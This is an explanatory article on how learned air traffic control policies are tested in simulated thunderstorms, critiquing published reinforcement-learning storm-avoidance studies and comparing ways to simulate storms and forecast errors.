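# Testing learned air traffic control policies in simulated thunderstorms, and whether the results hold in real airspace

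## The control task, the storm hazard and the claim being tested

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and directs them along their routes. Researchers have tried to automate it for more than fifty years. Many now work with learned policies, which are functions, usually neural networks, that take in a description of the traffic and weather and return an instruction, such as a turn of 20 degrees to the left. Researchers train these policies by trial and error over many simulated flights instead of writing the rules by hand, then usually test them in the same simulator or a similar one.

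Thunderstorms are an obvious test for such a policy because they disrupt traffic quickly and differently each time. They are also hard to simulate well, so a good score in simulated storms may come from a good policy or from an unrealistically easy simulator. Judging a test is mostly a matter of determining which one explains the score.

### What an en route controller does

En route controllers manage aircraft between the airspace around the departure airport and the airspace around the destination. Each works a sector, a block of airspace with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. Two controllers often share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots, and the planner agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. The executive controller gives instructions called clearances, such as "climb to flight level 350" (roughly 35,000 feet)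 or "turn right heading 120".

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, teaches it to beginners. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Under safety, trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Beyond this minimum, instructors teach trainees to aim to leave aircraft safe even if the controller gives no further instruction.

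Suppose a pilot asks to climb through the level of another aircraft on a crossing path. One trainee controller might clear the whole climb at once and plan to turn the other aircraft two minutes later. That might work, but if the radio frequency were blocked, the trainee couldn't give the turn instruction and the two aircraft would remain in conflict. A safer trainee would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and turn that aircraft behind the climbing one before clearing the rest of the climb. A simulator that measures only the distance between aircraft may give both trainees the same score.

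The minimum permitted distances between aircraft, called separation minima, vary with airspace and equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the FAA order that binds its controllers, sets a minimum of 5 miles for en route radar below flight level 600 and 10 miles at or above that level. In designated areas with good enough surveillance, the minimum is 3 miles up to flight level 230. Below flight level 600, controllers must also keep aircraft 2.5 miles from the edge of a neighbouring radar-controlled sector unless they have coordinated with the controller there.

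A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and the vertical minimum at the same time. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart are legally separated if their levels differ by 1,000 feet, but two at the same level have lost separation even at 4.9 nautical miles, or about 9 kilometres. A count of these losses therefore measures how often aircraft breach the minimums, and estimating collision risk from it takes further steps.

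All of this is tactical control, which directs individual aircraft minute by minute, whereas flow management regulates the number of flights hours ahead. The FAA describes its national command center as balancing traffic demand with system capacity across up to 50,000 flights a day. Flow managers delay or reroute flights so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. If they make a mistake, flights are delayed unnecessarily or a sector becomes overloaded, but a tactical controller can still prevent a loss of separation. When a tactical controller makes a mistake, there are far fewer safeguards left and much less time to correct it.

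### What a thunderstorm does to the traffic

A thunderstorm consists of one or more cells, columns of violently rising and sinking air that grow, drift and dissipate within tens of minutes. Forecasters track them with nowcasts, short-range forecasts based mostly on radar and satellite data. Miran Stojnić, a weather specialist at Croatia Control, told the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, that advanced nowcast systems offer high predictability for at least 15 to 30 minutes. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 110 to 225 nautical miles in that time. A controller can use such a forecast to plan one aircraft's route past a storm, but a flow manager setting traffic levels for the afternoon needs a forecast that covers several hours.

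In simulations, the controller or the policy often steers each aircraft around the storm. In practice, it is often the pilots who watch the weather on their own radar and ask to deviate. Under the FAA's *Section 6. Weather Information*, a controller who approves a sideways deviation authorises the pilot to manoeuvre left or right within stated limits, so the controller knows the corridor but not the exact path. If other traffic rules out the request, the controller must find an alternative that avoids both the traffic and the weather. In AVweb's *Navigating the Nasties*, a radar controller writes that sideways requests are generally easier to grant than altitude changes, and that a pilot may depart from the clearance in an emergency. According to *Adverse weather deviations*, EUROCONTROL issued a safety message in 2011 in response to reports that some pilots, once clear of the storm, had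 returned to their route without asking or telling the controller.

Controllers have only a coarse picture of the storm. En route controllers in the United States describe the weakest precipitation on their displays as "moderate" and the strongest as "heavy to extreme". The FAA forbids them to use the word "turbulence" for anything that comes from radar, although turbulence is a large part of what pilots want to avoid.

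When storm cells block the usual routes, aircraft bunch in the remaining gaps. *ATC Operations in Weather Avoidance Scenarios* attributes the rise in controllers' workload partly to the irregular flow, which is hard to anticipate because the cells keep changing and each crew makes its own routing decisions. Very dense cells can also weaken radar and radio signals, so a controller may lose radar or radio contact with an aircraft.

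EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, attributed 29.7% of en route flow-management delay in 2023 to adverse weather. *A Multi-Aircraft Co-Operative Trajectory Planning Model Under Dynamic Thunderstorm Cells* (Pang, Hu and colleagues) cites the figure and notes that weather had never before been the leading cause. The figure covers all adverse weather, not only thunderstorms, and it measures delay, not danger. The paper also explains that when the forecast behind a flow restriction proves wrong, too many aircraft converge on one piece of airspace, and the tactical controllers have to manage the congestion.

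### How trial and error produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) set out its standard formulation, the Markov decision process, in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

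In an invented example, two airliners fly east at the same level at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is 10 miles north of aircraft A and holds its course. A storm cell with a radius of 10 miles, including a safety margin, is centred 45 miles straight ahead of A and drifts south at 30 knots.

The state is the position, heading, speed and level of both aircraft, plus the centre, size and drift of the cell. Every 30 seconds the policy chooses one of three actions for A: hold the heading, turn 20 degrees left, or turn 20 degrees right. The transition function then advances the aircraft and the storm by 30 seconds. In this example, the reward subtracts 100 points for a loss of separation, 40 for a storm incursion (entering the cell or its margin), and 1 for each extra mile flown.

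If A holds its heading, it enters the storm and receives a reward of −40. A left turn is the shorter way round because the cell is drifting south, and if B weren't there it would add only 2 or 3 miles. But the turn carries A north at about 2.6 miles a minute, and within about two minutes A is less than 5 miles from B. With γ at 0.99, that loss of separation, four steps ahead, counts as −96 at the moment of the turn. A right turn takes A about 13 miles south to stay ahead of the drifting cell and adds about 5 miles. Training would therefore lead the policy to turn right. If the policy could also steer B, it could move B 2 miles north and send A north of the cell, which would add only about 3 miles for the two aircraft combined. Pang and colleagues train for this kind of cooperation.

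Either of two faults in the simulator could let the policy score perfectly there and still make a mistake in real airspace. The first is in the transition function. If storm cells never move in training, the policy learns that 10 miles south is far enough, and with this storm in a real sky it would cut about 3 miles into the margin. The second is in the reward, which has no term for sector boundaries. If the sector ends 15 miles south of A's original track, the right turn brings A within 2 miles of the boundary, which the FAA's rule forbids without coordination, but training would never discourage the turn.

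Researchers still need simulators. Most current methods are not given the transition function, so they learn by trying actions and observing what follows. A 100-point penalty for losing separation shapes the policy only if losses of separation happen during training, and researchers cannot cause those on passenger flights. Recorded traffic is a poor substitute because it shows only what followed the controller's instruction, not what would have followed the policy's, and because competent controllers leave few failures to learn from. Pang and colleagues therefore built their own simulator, with moving storm cells, for training. They also assumed fully autonomous operation, with no intervention by pilots or controllers, which excludes requests, approvals and unannounced turns.

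### What it would mean for the result to hold

"It works in simulation, so it should work in real airspace" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the policy fails at the same rate in both settings, that competing policies rank in the same order in both, or that the policy fails in the same situations in both.

The invented figures below count failures, meaning losses of separation and storm incursions together, per 10,000 storm encounters.

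| Policy | Failures in the simulator | Failures in real airspace |
|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | 80 |
| L | 50 | 150 |
| M | 90 | 315 |

The failure rates do not transfer, because the simulator understates K's by a factor of four, L's by three and M's by three and a half. It still ranks the three policies correctly, so a team that used it only to choose among them would choose correctly. A simulator would probably produce this pattern if it omitted a hazard that hurts every policy about equally, such as pilots who are slow to turn.

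It may not hurt K and L equally. Suppose K gets its low count by leaving a margin of only 1 mile around storms and other aircraft, while L leaves 4 miles. A pilot who starts a turn 30 seconds late flies almost 4 miles further before turning. K's real count might then be 400 while L's stays near 150, which would reverse their order. There is some reason to worry about this case, because a reward that penalizes every extra mile pushes training towards thin margins.

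A policy may also fail in different ways in the simulator and in real airspace. Of K's 20 simulated failures, perhaps 16 involve storm cells that grew unexpectedly, whereas 60 of its 80 real failures involve two aircraft and a late turn. Engineers working from the simulator would spend a year improving storm prediction and leave most of the real failures unaddressed. If every policy had the same failure rate in both settings, the ranking would also be the same, but neither matching rates nor a matching ranking would guarantee the same kinds of failure.

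A team choosing which design to develop further needs only the ranking of policies to hold in real airspace, but a team claiming that a policy is safe enough to use also needs the rate at which aircraft lose separation to hold. Modest errors in that rate matter at real traffic volumes. EUROCONTROL (2026) reports that its Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025. One loss of separation per 100,000 flights would mean about 18 a year there, and four per 100,000 would mean about 73.

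For learned policies nobody can yet fill in the right-hand column of such a table, because none of them controls airliners.

### Which decisions are automated in late 2026

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation anywhere makes a controller's tactical decisions. Controllers have software that predicts flight paths and flags likely conflicts, but they work out the solutions themselves. Carvell and colleagues also say that current tools don't suggest what to do. That is a little too sweeping, because LORD, a tool Maastricht's controllers have used since March 2024, draws the whole range of safe and unsafe actions on the screen, and the controller picks one (TU Delft, 2024). SMART, which the FAA extended to all 22 of its en route centers in November 2026, is a flow management tool and does not separate aircraft (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

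The closest system to automated tactical control is also at Maastricht. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would propose the best conflict-free solutions and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. ARGOS was still a prototype when Carvell and colleagues wrote, and it uses hand-built rules of thumb (heuristics) rather than learning. On 23 July 2026, EUROCONTROL signed a contract for a programmer to work on the prototype (*Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC*, 2026), so development evidently continues.

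Everything else is research. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, reports simulator sessions with Airbus on a digital assistant for conflict resolution. For storms, Stojnić led the exercise in Amsterdam that added storm outlines to a conflict-detection tool. The controllers who tried it said in questionnaires and discussion that this was workable. The exercise left advice on resolving the conflicts to a later project. Not all researchers expect learned policies to reach operational use first. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) grant that reinforcement learning performs strongly, but they consider it difficult to verify and explain, and they base their own agent on rules.

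## Testing a policy in simulated storms: a published case step by step

Pang and colleagues published their storm study in *Advanced Engineering Informatics* in 2025. It is a useful case because they tested one policy in several ways and reported the bad results along with the good ones. They report in the abstract a loss of separation rate of 2% for storms on known paths and 4% for storms on random paths. In the hardest storm test, however, 34% of the aircraft flew into a storm.

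### The simulated airspace

The airspace is a square, 200 nautical miles on each side, with a single flight level. Every aircraft flies at a constant 400 knots. The policy can change only an aircraft's heading, by up to 30 degrees left or right every 12 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 1.3 nautical miles. A simulated aircraft turns to its new heading instantly, which an airliner could not do.

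Two storm cells cross the square at 50 to 90 knots. Each is an ellipse that changes shape once a minute, with a longest radius of 10 to 25 miles and a 5-mile margin around it. The simulator records a storm incursion when an aircraft's distance from the centre of the cell is less than the longest radius plus the margin. It can therefore record an incursion when an aircraft passes the narrow side of the ellipse, even if the aircraft stays outside the margin.

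For each training run, the simulator generated new random routes, each at least 100 miles long, and placed five aircraft on them. A run lasted at most 150 steps, or 30 minutes. Pang and colleagues trained the policy over 20,000 runs, or at most 10,000 hours of simulated time.

Pang and colleagues used two neural networks. The actor takes in what an aircraft can sense and outputs a turn. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow from that turn, and training adjusts the actor towards turns with high estimates. All the aircraft share these networks, so each benefits from the others' experience. After training, each aircraft runs the actor on its own observations, and nobody directs the traffic as a whole. The researchers had oceanic airspace in mind, where controllers have no radar. They tested how aircraft that all run the same policy keep themselves apart, which overlaps with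 a controller's job but is not the same.

### How the reward ranks the failures

The published reward has five terms. It subtracts 10 points for a loss of separation and 8 for a storm incursion. It adds 10 when the aircraft reaches the exit waypoint, where it rejoins its route. It subtracts 1 point for a full 30-degree turn and proportionally less for smaller turns. At each step, it also subtracts up to half a point, depending on how far the aircraft still is from its exit.

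The weights of 10 for losing separation and 8 for a storm incursion determine how the policy trades one risk against the other. Suppose an aircraft must pass either close to a storm on its left, with a 24% risk of incursion, or close to another aircraft on its right, with a 20% risk of losing separation. The average penalty is 0.24 × 8 = 1.92 points for going left and 0.20 × 10 = 2.00 points for going right. A policy trained on this reward should go left, although it is more likely to fail there, whereas with equal weights it should go right.

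Pang and colleagues use these weights to explain why storm incursions rose in dense traffic while losses of separation barely did. The weights are probably only part of the reason, because a ratio of 10 to 8 changes the decision only when the two risks are already close. The other aircraft also run the same policy and turn away, which a storm does not do, and this may matter more. Training a second policy with the weights reversed would help to separate the two explanations, but they report no such test. They did multiply all the rewards by 2, 5 and 10, with little effect on the results, but this left the ratio unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the ratio affects which failure the policy accepts.

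The discount factor also shapes the policy. It is 0.95 for each 12-second step, so a 10-point penalty 10 minutes ahead counts as only 0.8 points now, less than the penalty for one full turn. The reward therefore provides little incentive to resolve a conflict early, as NATS teaches its trainee controllers to do.

Two more penalties appear only in the ablation tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time and train the policy again. One penalty grows as another aircraft comes closer than 30 miles, and the other does the same for storms. Neither is in the published formula, so anyone who rebuilt the policy from the formula would train a different one. The full policy had no losses of separation and 2% storm incursions. Without the aircraft penalty, those figures rose to 4% and 7%, and without the storm penalty, they rose to 4% and 11%. Removing the term for distance to the exit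 hurt performance the most. Only 45% of the aircraft reached their exits, and 37% wandered until time ran out.

### Results on known and random storm paths

Pang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. The percentages below are shares of all the aircraft in those runs, and each range goes from the result in the mildest setting to the worst result.

| Test | Lost separation | Entered a storm | Reached the exit |
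|---|---|---|---|
| Four to eight aircraft on Singapore routes | 0–1% | 0–5% | 100–95% |
| Four to eight aircraft on two new route layouts | 0% | 0–2% | 100–98% |
| One to three cells on random paths | 0–4% | 5–34% | 94–63% |
| Thirty aircraft with uncertain arrival times | 1–38% | 1–3% | 98–60% |

Pang and colleagues call the Singapore test a real-world scenario. It uses a real map, with routes N884, M767 and M768 and the two waypoints where they cross, over the sea in the region that Singapore manages. But the simulator generated the traffic and the two storm cells, without using recorded flights or storms. The cells always moved from north-west to south-east.

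The separation standard also came from outside that airspace. Aircraft following one another on these routes normally stay 10 minutes apart, or about 67 miles at 400 knots. Pang and colleagues halved the spacing at entry to test a doubled capacity, then counted a loss of separation only when two aircraft came within 5 miles of each other. That is a typical minimum for airspace with radar, which this airspace lacks. A score of zero therefore does not mean the aircraft kept to the spacing now in force there.

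As traffic on the Singapore routes rose from four aircraft to eight, the storm incursion rate per aircraft was 0%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. With eight aircraft in each run, a 5% rate means 40 incursions in 100 runs. If incursions were independent, about a third of the runs would contain at least one. A supervisor responsible for the whole airspace would care more about that share of runs than about the rate per aircraft.

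The new route layouts had larger storms, with a radius of 25 miles, and Pang and colleagues present them as a harder test, but the results were better. With eight aircraft, storm incursions were 2% on one layout and 1% on the other. None of the 3,600 aircraft in the whole test lost separation, though that is far too few flights to show that the rate of such losses is low enough for airliners. These routes may leave more room to go around storms. There may also have been fewer storms, since a later comparison on one of the layouts used a single cell.

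Up to this point the storms had followed predictable paths. Pang and colleagues then let them move at random, with one, two or three cells that were either small (15-mile radius) or large (25-mile radius).

| Storm cells | Share of airspace covered | Lost separation | Entered a storm | Reached the exit | Distance flown ÷ planned (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small | 1.8% | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1.14 ± 0.28 |
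| 2 small | 3.5% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 1.22 ± 0.60 |
| 3 small | 5.3% | 3% | 11% | 86% | 1.26 ± 0.76 |
| 1 large | 4.9% | 4% | 10% | 86% | 1.20 ± 0.66 |
| 2 large | 9.8% | 4% | 24% | 72% | 1.29 ± 0.92 |
| 3 large | 14.7% | 3% | 34% | 63% | 1.25 ± 0.90 |

As many aircraft ended up in a single small cell on a random path, covering less than 2% of the airspace, as in two cells on predictable paths in the busiest Singapore traffic. Pang and colleagues conclude that the policy needs a forecast of each storm's path, which they leave to future work. This is the study's most important result for anyone considering the policy for real use, because the paths of real storms are not known in advance.

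Pang and colleagues use "loss of separation" both for two aircraft that come too close and for an aircraft that enters a storm, which makes the abstract hard to interpret. The 4% for random paths matches the highest rate at which aircraft came too close to each other. The 2% for known paths could refer to either event. It matches the rate of storm incursions with five or six aircraft on the Singapore routes. It is also the upper limit they give for aircraft coming too close to each other in a comparison with another learning method, although the highest such rate in the Singapore and route-layout tests was 1%. If the 2% counts storm incursions, the corresponding figure for random paths is 5 to 34%. If it counts aircraft that came too close to each other, the abstract gives no rate for storm incursions, even though the study is about avoiding storms.

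### What the counts leave out

In every setting, the shares of aircraft that lost separation, entered a storm or reached the exit add up to 100%, so each aircraft seems to have had exactly one outcome. The simulator probably stopped following an aircraft after its first failure. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a study of drones, explicitly states such a rule. Its simulator removes both aircraft as soon as they come close enough for a near mid-air collision.

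Under a rule like that, an aircraft that entered a storm and then swerved into another aircraft's path would count only as a storm incursion. Removing it would also leave more room for the remaining aircraft. With three large cells, a third of the aircraft failed by entering a storm, so fewer remained to lose separation from one another. This may partly explain the low 3% rate of lost separation in that row.

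The distance figures have a similar weakness. Aircraft flew 29% further than planned with two large cells but only 25% further with three, even though the weather was worse, possibly because flights that ended in a storm were cut short. The standard deviations are more informative than the means. With three cells, the ratio of flown to planned distance had a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so some aircraft must have flown nearly twice the planned distance or more.

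Uncertain arrival times caused the opposite problem, because the results then included failures that the policy could not have prevented. Pang and colleagues planned for 30 aircraft to enter 10 minutes apart, then added random errors to their entry times. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, 1% of the aircraft lost separation. This rose to 2% at 90 seconds, 6% at 3.5 minutes and 38% at 7.5 minutes. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies 5 miles in 45 seconds, so two aircraft that enter at the same waypoint less than 45 seconds apart have lost separation before the policy can turn either of them. Pang and colleagues attribute the 38% to conflicts of this kind. In controlled airspace, the neighbouring sector would be partly responsible for preventing them. Still, the 38% does not fit their conclusion, where they put losses of separation between aircraft at 0 to 4% across all tested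 scenarios.

### The methods it beat

The first baseline, Fast Marching Tree, is a path planner that scatters 2,000 points over the airspace and links them into an efficient route that avoids the storms and the other aircraft. Pang and colleagues ran it on one of the new layouts with a single storm cell. With the planning settings unchanged, 6% of the aircraft lost separation when there were four in the airspace, 12% when there were six and 17% when there were eight. The learned policy had no losses of separation on that layout. The two failed to avoid storms at similar rates, 1% for the planner and 0 to 1% for the policy.

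The planner was also too slow to keep up with the traffic. Each step lasts 12 seconds, but the planner needed 19 seconds per step with six aircraft and 41 seconds with eight. The policy needed less than 0.02 seconds. But the planner's routes included sudden 180-degree reversals, and it had no way to coordinate the aircraft, so beating it is weak evidence that a learned policy would beat a good planner.

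The second baseline used the same family of learning methods, but one network steered all the aircraft at once. With ten aircraft, 49% entered a storm and fewer than half reached their exits. Under the policy with separate decisions, storm incursions stayed below 10% and more than 92% of the aircraft reached their exits. The single network produced shorter flights, which Pang and colleagues credit to its view of the whole airspace. Another possible explanation is that flying through a storm is shorter than flying around it.

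Neither baseline represents what pilots and controllers do now, so the comparisons cannot show whether the policy would improve on current practice. A three-page version of the study, *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Flight Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also appears to compare the planner and the policy on different scenarios. Its table lists exit rates with six aircraft of 87% for the planner and 98% for the policy, but the planner's results match those from the new layout with one storm, while the policy's match those from the Singapore routes with two. The policy scored 100% on the planner's layout, so the mismatch understates its lead.

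### The 2026 follow-up

In May 2026 the same group added a safety filter in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They divide the possible headings into twelve 30-degree sectors and mark those that would lead to a loss of separation or a storm incursion. A separate network, trained beforehand, then replaces an unsafe heading with the nearest safe one. In the main test, with four to eight aircraft, none lost separation and at most 1% entered a storm.

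The filter looks like an improvement, but Pang and colleagues assumed that the aircraft observe storm tracks without uncertainty. They don't report repeating the test with random storm paths, where the earlier policy did worst. They did add random errors to the aircraft's positions. At the highest error level, 7.5% of the aircraft lost separation, 17.5% entered a storm and 75% reached their exits. These errors only lengthen or shorten each step along the aircraft's heading, so they never push an aircraft sideways as a crosswind would.

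They also report that the method scales to 45 aircraft, with 99% reaching their exits. But the airspace in that test was less crowded than in the test with eight aircraft. It was 600 miles square, which gives each aircraft 8,000 square miles instead of 5,000.

### Why results from different simulators cannot be ranked

In the 2025 study, 95% of aircraft reached their exits when there were eight on the Singapore routes. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 94.1% in dense traffic. The two figures describe different tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

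Li and colleagues simulate no storms. Their policy controls one aircraft among others and can change its speed as well as its heading, and move it between three flight levels, which gives it ways to resolve a conflict that Pang and colleagues rule out. But it can turn the aircraft only 5 degrees at a time. Their separation minimum is 10 kilometres, or 5.4 nautical miles, so two aircraft 5.2 nautical miles apart would count as a failure in their study but not in Pang and colleagues' study. They also report about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method, defining these as two aircraft at the same level within 200 metres of each other. Such events are far rarer and more dangerous than an ordinary loss of separation.

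Other studies use different measures. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports the time that aircraft spend too close together, so one long loss of separation can count for more than several brief ones. The reward in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes a success bonus that depends partly on issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. The policy in the 2025 storm study could issue 150 in half an hour. Pang and colleagues found that removing the penalty for turning made little difference to performance, but none of their four measures counts turns.

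More recent storm studies are more realistic in some respects. In *Priority-driven reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft trajectory optimisation under dynamic weather hazards*, Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2026) use weather radar observations and model the approach procedures at Hong Kong's airport in three dimensions. In *Dynamic Weather Avoidance Based on Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) base the aircraft's motion on BADA, a standard collection of aircraft performance data. These changes make the results more relevant to real flying but harder to compare with earlier ones, because a lower score might reflect a worse policy or a more demanding simulator.

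Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) point out in *BlueSky-Gym* that many research groups build their own simulators and scenarios from scratch, with different traffic densities and aircraft models, and often do not publish the code. Other researchers then have to rebuild a method before they can check it. To fix this, they built seven shared test environments on BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. The tasks include descending on time, merging into a stream of arrivals and crossing a busy sector. Each run starts from a new random situation, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of turns.

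They trained four standard algorithms on each task, and none performed best on all of them. One of the four, deep deterministic policy gradient, did not improve at all during training on the merging task, at least with the default settings. Pang and colleagues adapted this same algorithm for several aircraft. Success on one air traffic problem is therefore a poor predictor of an algorithm's performance on another.

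Groot and colleagues also advise against using the reward to compare methods, because researchers need to be free to change it. If Pang and colleagues cut the storm penalty from 8 points to 4, the same flights through the same storms would get a higher total reward, but the number of events and the extra miles flown would not change.

The first release of BlueSky-Gym cannot settle disagreements about how well learned policies handle storms, because it trains one aircraft at a time and its only obstacles, apart from other aircraft, are stationary. BlueSky itself offered only wind and a simple turbulence model, so Posker (2025) had to write a custom storm model for a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the potential of Deep-Q Networks for weather avoidance in aviation*. The trained policies avoided all the bad weather in most runs, which is encouraging, but the result cannot be compared with those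 of other studies because the storm model was custom.

### A checklist for reading a simulated storm study

1. Write down what counts as a failure and what the authors divide by. Rates per aircraft, per run and per flight hour can differ several times over.
2. Find out what the simulator does with an aircraft after its first failure.
3. Match each figure in the abstract to a row in the results, and check that figures quoted together count the same kind of event.
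4. List what changed from one run to the next. If the storms always cross in the same direction, a hundred runs mostly test the traffic.
5. Check how much the policy knew about where the storms were going, and whether a nowcast could have supplied it.
6. Look for the number of instructions per aircraft, and ask whether a controller could give that many by radio.
7. Divide the area by the number of aircraft before accepting a claim about dense traffic.
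8. Make sure that the baselines flew the same scenarios and that someone might plausibly use them.
9. Check whether the distance figures include aircraft that never arrived.
10. See whether the published reward and code are complete enough to train the policy again.
11. Find the worst result in the paper, then look for the same test in the group's later work.

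## Building simulated storms and checking them against real ones

Real storms are less predictable than the regular tracks in Pang and colleagues' tests but more predictable than the random paths. Forecasters can predict them fairly well a few minutes ahead and much less well an hour ahead. A storm incursion rate measured in simulation will hold in real airspace only if the simulated storms develop like real ones and the simulated forecasts have the same kinds of errors as real forecasts. The simulator also needs a rule for which weather counts as forbidden, and pilots do not agree on one.

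### Where the storms can come from

The simplest simulated storm is a circle or ellipse that moves across the map. It takes almost no computation, and researchers can vary its size and speed separately to see which causes failures. But the cells never form or dissipate, they have no tops that an aircraft could fly over, and a gap between two cells closes only when their tracks converge.

A more realistic option is to let the cells drift and grow by random amounts that match real forecast errors. Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2018), in *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development*, did this with 720 nowcast files from the Spanish meteorological agency. Each file gives the centre and outer limits of every storm cell and the centre's predicted position at ten-minute intervals up to an hour ahead, but not the cell's predicted size.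 The researchers compared the files with later observations to measure how far the centres strayed from the predictions and how quickly the cells grew or shrank.

In the east-west direction, with τ counting ten-minute steps from now, their model is:

- **Centre:** x(τ) = x̂(τ) + η(τ), where x̂(τ) is the predicted centre and η(τ) is a random error.
- **Width:** w(τ) = w(0) + Δw₁ + … + Δw_τ, where each Δw is a random change over one step.
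- **Eastern edge:** e(τ) = x(τ) + [e(0) − x(0)] + ½(Δw₁ + … + Δw_τ), which is the new centre, plus the original distance from centre to edge, plus half the growth.

The same equations apply in the north-south direction. Both the position errors and the size changes follow a logistic distribution, with density f(η) = e^(−(η−m)/s) / (s[1 + e^(−(η−m)/s)]²), where m is the mean and s sets the spread. This distribution is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an error of more than three standard deviations is about three times as likely. Position errors vary more at longer forecast times, and size changes vary more for large cells, which grow and decay faster than small ones.

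In an invented example, a nowcast puts the centre of a storm cell 30 miles east of a waypoint in 20 minutes. The cell is now 16 miles wide. The model draws a position error of +4 miles and two size changes of +3 and +1 miles, so the simulated cell is centred at 34 miles and is 20 miles wide, with its eastern edge at 44 miles. Someone who trusted the nowcast and assumed a constant size would expect that edge at 38 miles. An aircraft that planned to pass 5 miles east of the expected edge would be inside the cell.

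The model is based on only 720 files, all from five days in December 2016, so it may not represent summer storms well. Hentzen and colleagues dropped the 50- and 60-minute predictions from the fit because so many cells had vanished after 40 minutes. The nowcasts also contain no information about cells that form, split or merge. The researchers partly compensated by grouping neighbouring cells into larger ellipses, so that a new cell often appears inside a region that the planner already avoids. This helps the planner, but a simulator would still lack the new cells.

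A storm generator built from this model must also link the position errors over time. Because Hentzen and colleagues wanted the probability of a storm at each place and time, they could draw the error for each forecast time separately. If a simulator did that, a cell might be 3 miles ahead of its predicted position after ten minutes and 4 miles behind it after twenty, which no real storm would do.

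Hentzen and colleagues tested the model by planning flights through the storms of 19 December, one of the five days in the sample, and simulating each flight 10,000 times against the cells actually observed. For one flight with a 40-minute limit, the model predicted a 56% chance of arriving without entering a storm, and 88% of the simulated flights succeeded. With a 60-minute limit, it predicted 100%, and about 95% succeeded. They describe the first discrepancy as harmless caution, but the second is more dangerous because the model overestimated the chance of avoiding storms. Neither discrepancy means much on its own, since both come from a single morning's weather.

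A simulator can include new cells by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts from one starting point that each show a different way the weather might develop. Hentzen and colleagues describe an experimental Météo-France product that builds an ensemble from successive runs of a numerical weather model. The simulator can take any one member as the true storm, but it should not use the average. If a line of storms has a gap in a different place in each of ten members, their average shows weaker rain along the whole line and no clear gap.

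Replay uses radar pictures recorded on real days. It includes lines of storms, new cells and closing gaps without anyone having to model them. It also avoids the main objection to training on recorded traffic, because aircraft do not affect how a storm develops. Replay is limited by the number of days in the archive and the time between pictures. Pictures are commonly five minutes apart, and an aircraft at 400 knots flies 33 nautical miles in that time. The simulator has to move the cells between pictures, because fading one picture into the next would make storms dissolve in one place and appear in another.

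Generative nowcasting models, which several groups published in 2025 and 2026, could in principle supply far more storms than any archive. These neural networks learn from radar archives and turn a short radar history plus random noise into a possible sequence of future radar images. Changing the noise changes the sequence, so a team could start from one recorded afternoon and generate a hundred ways it might have continued. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) justifies the approach by arguing that the recent past only partly determines how storms grow and decay.

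A hundred forecasts of the same storm may differ less than they seem to. In *ForeSay* (Ling, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model first predicts in words how the storm will evolve overall. All members of the ensemble then share the early computing steps, which fix the storm's track, and differ only in local detail. This saves computing time and keeps heavy rain from blurring when the members are averaged. But a team testing a policy would get many versions of a storm in nearly the same place, so it would need to vary the overall scenario as well. Forecast length is less of a limit, since *MW-Nowcast* (2026) covers six hours.

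| Source of storms | Lines of storms | New cells | Cloud tops | Gaps that close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ellipses | Only if placed by hand | No | No | Only when tracks converge |
| Random growth and drift | Only those present at the start | No | No | Yes, as cells grow or drift |
| Weather-model ensemble | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of recorded days | Yes | Yes | If the archive includes them | Yes |
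| Generative nowcasting | Yes, if learned well | Yes | Only in three-dimensional models | Yes, if learned well |

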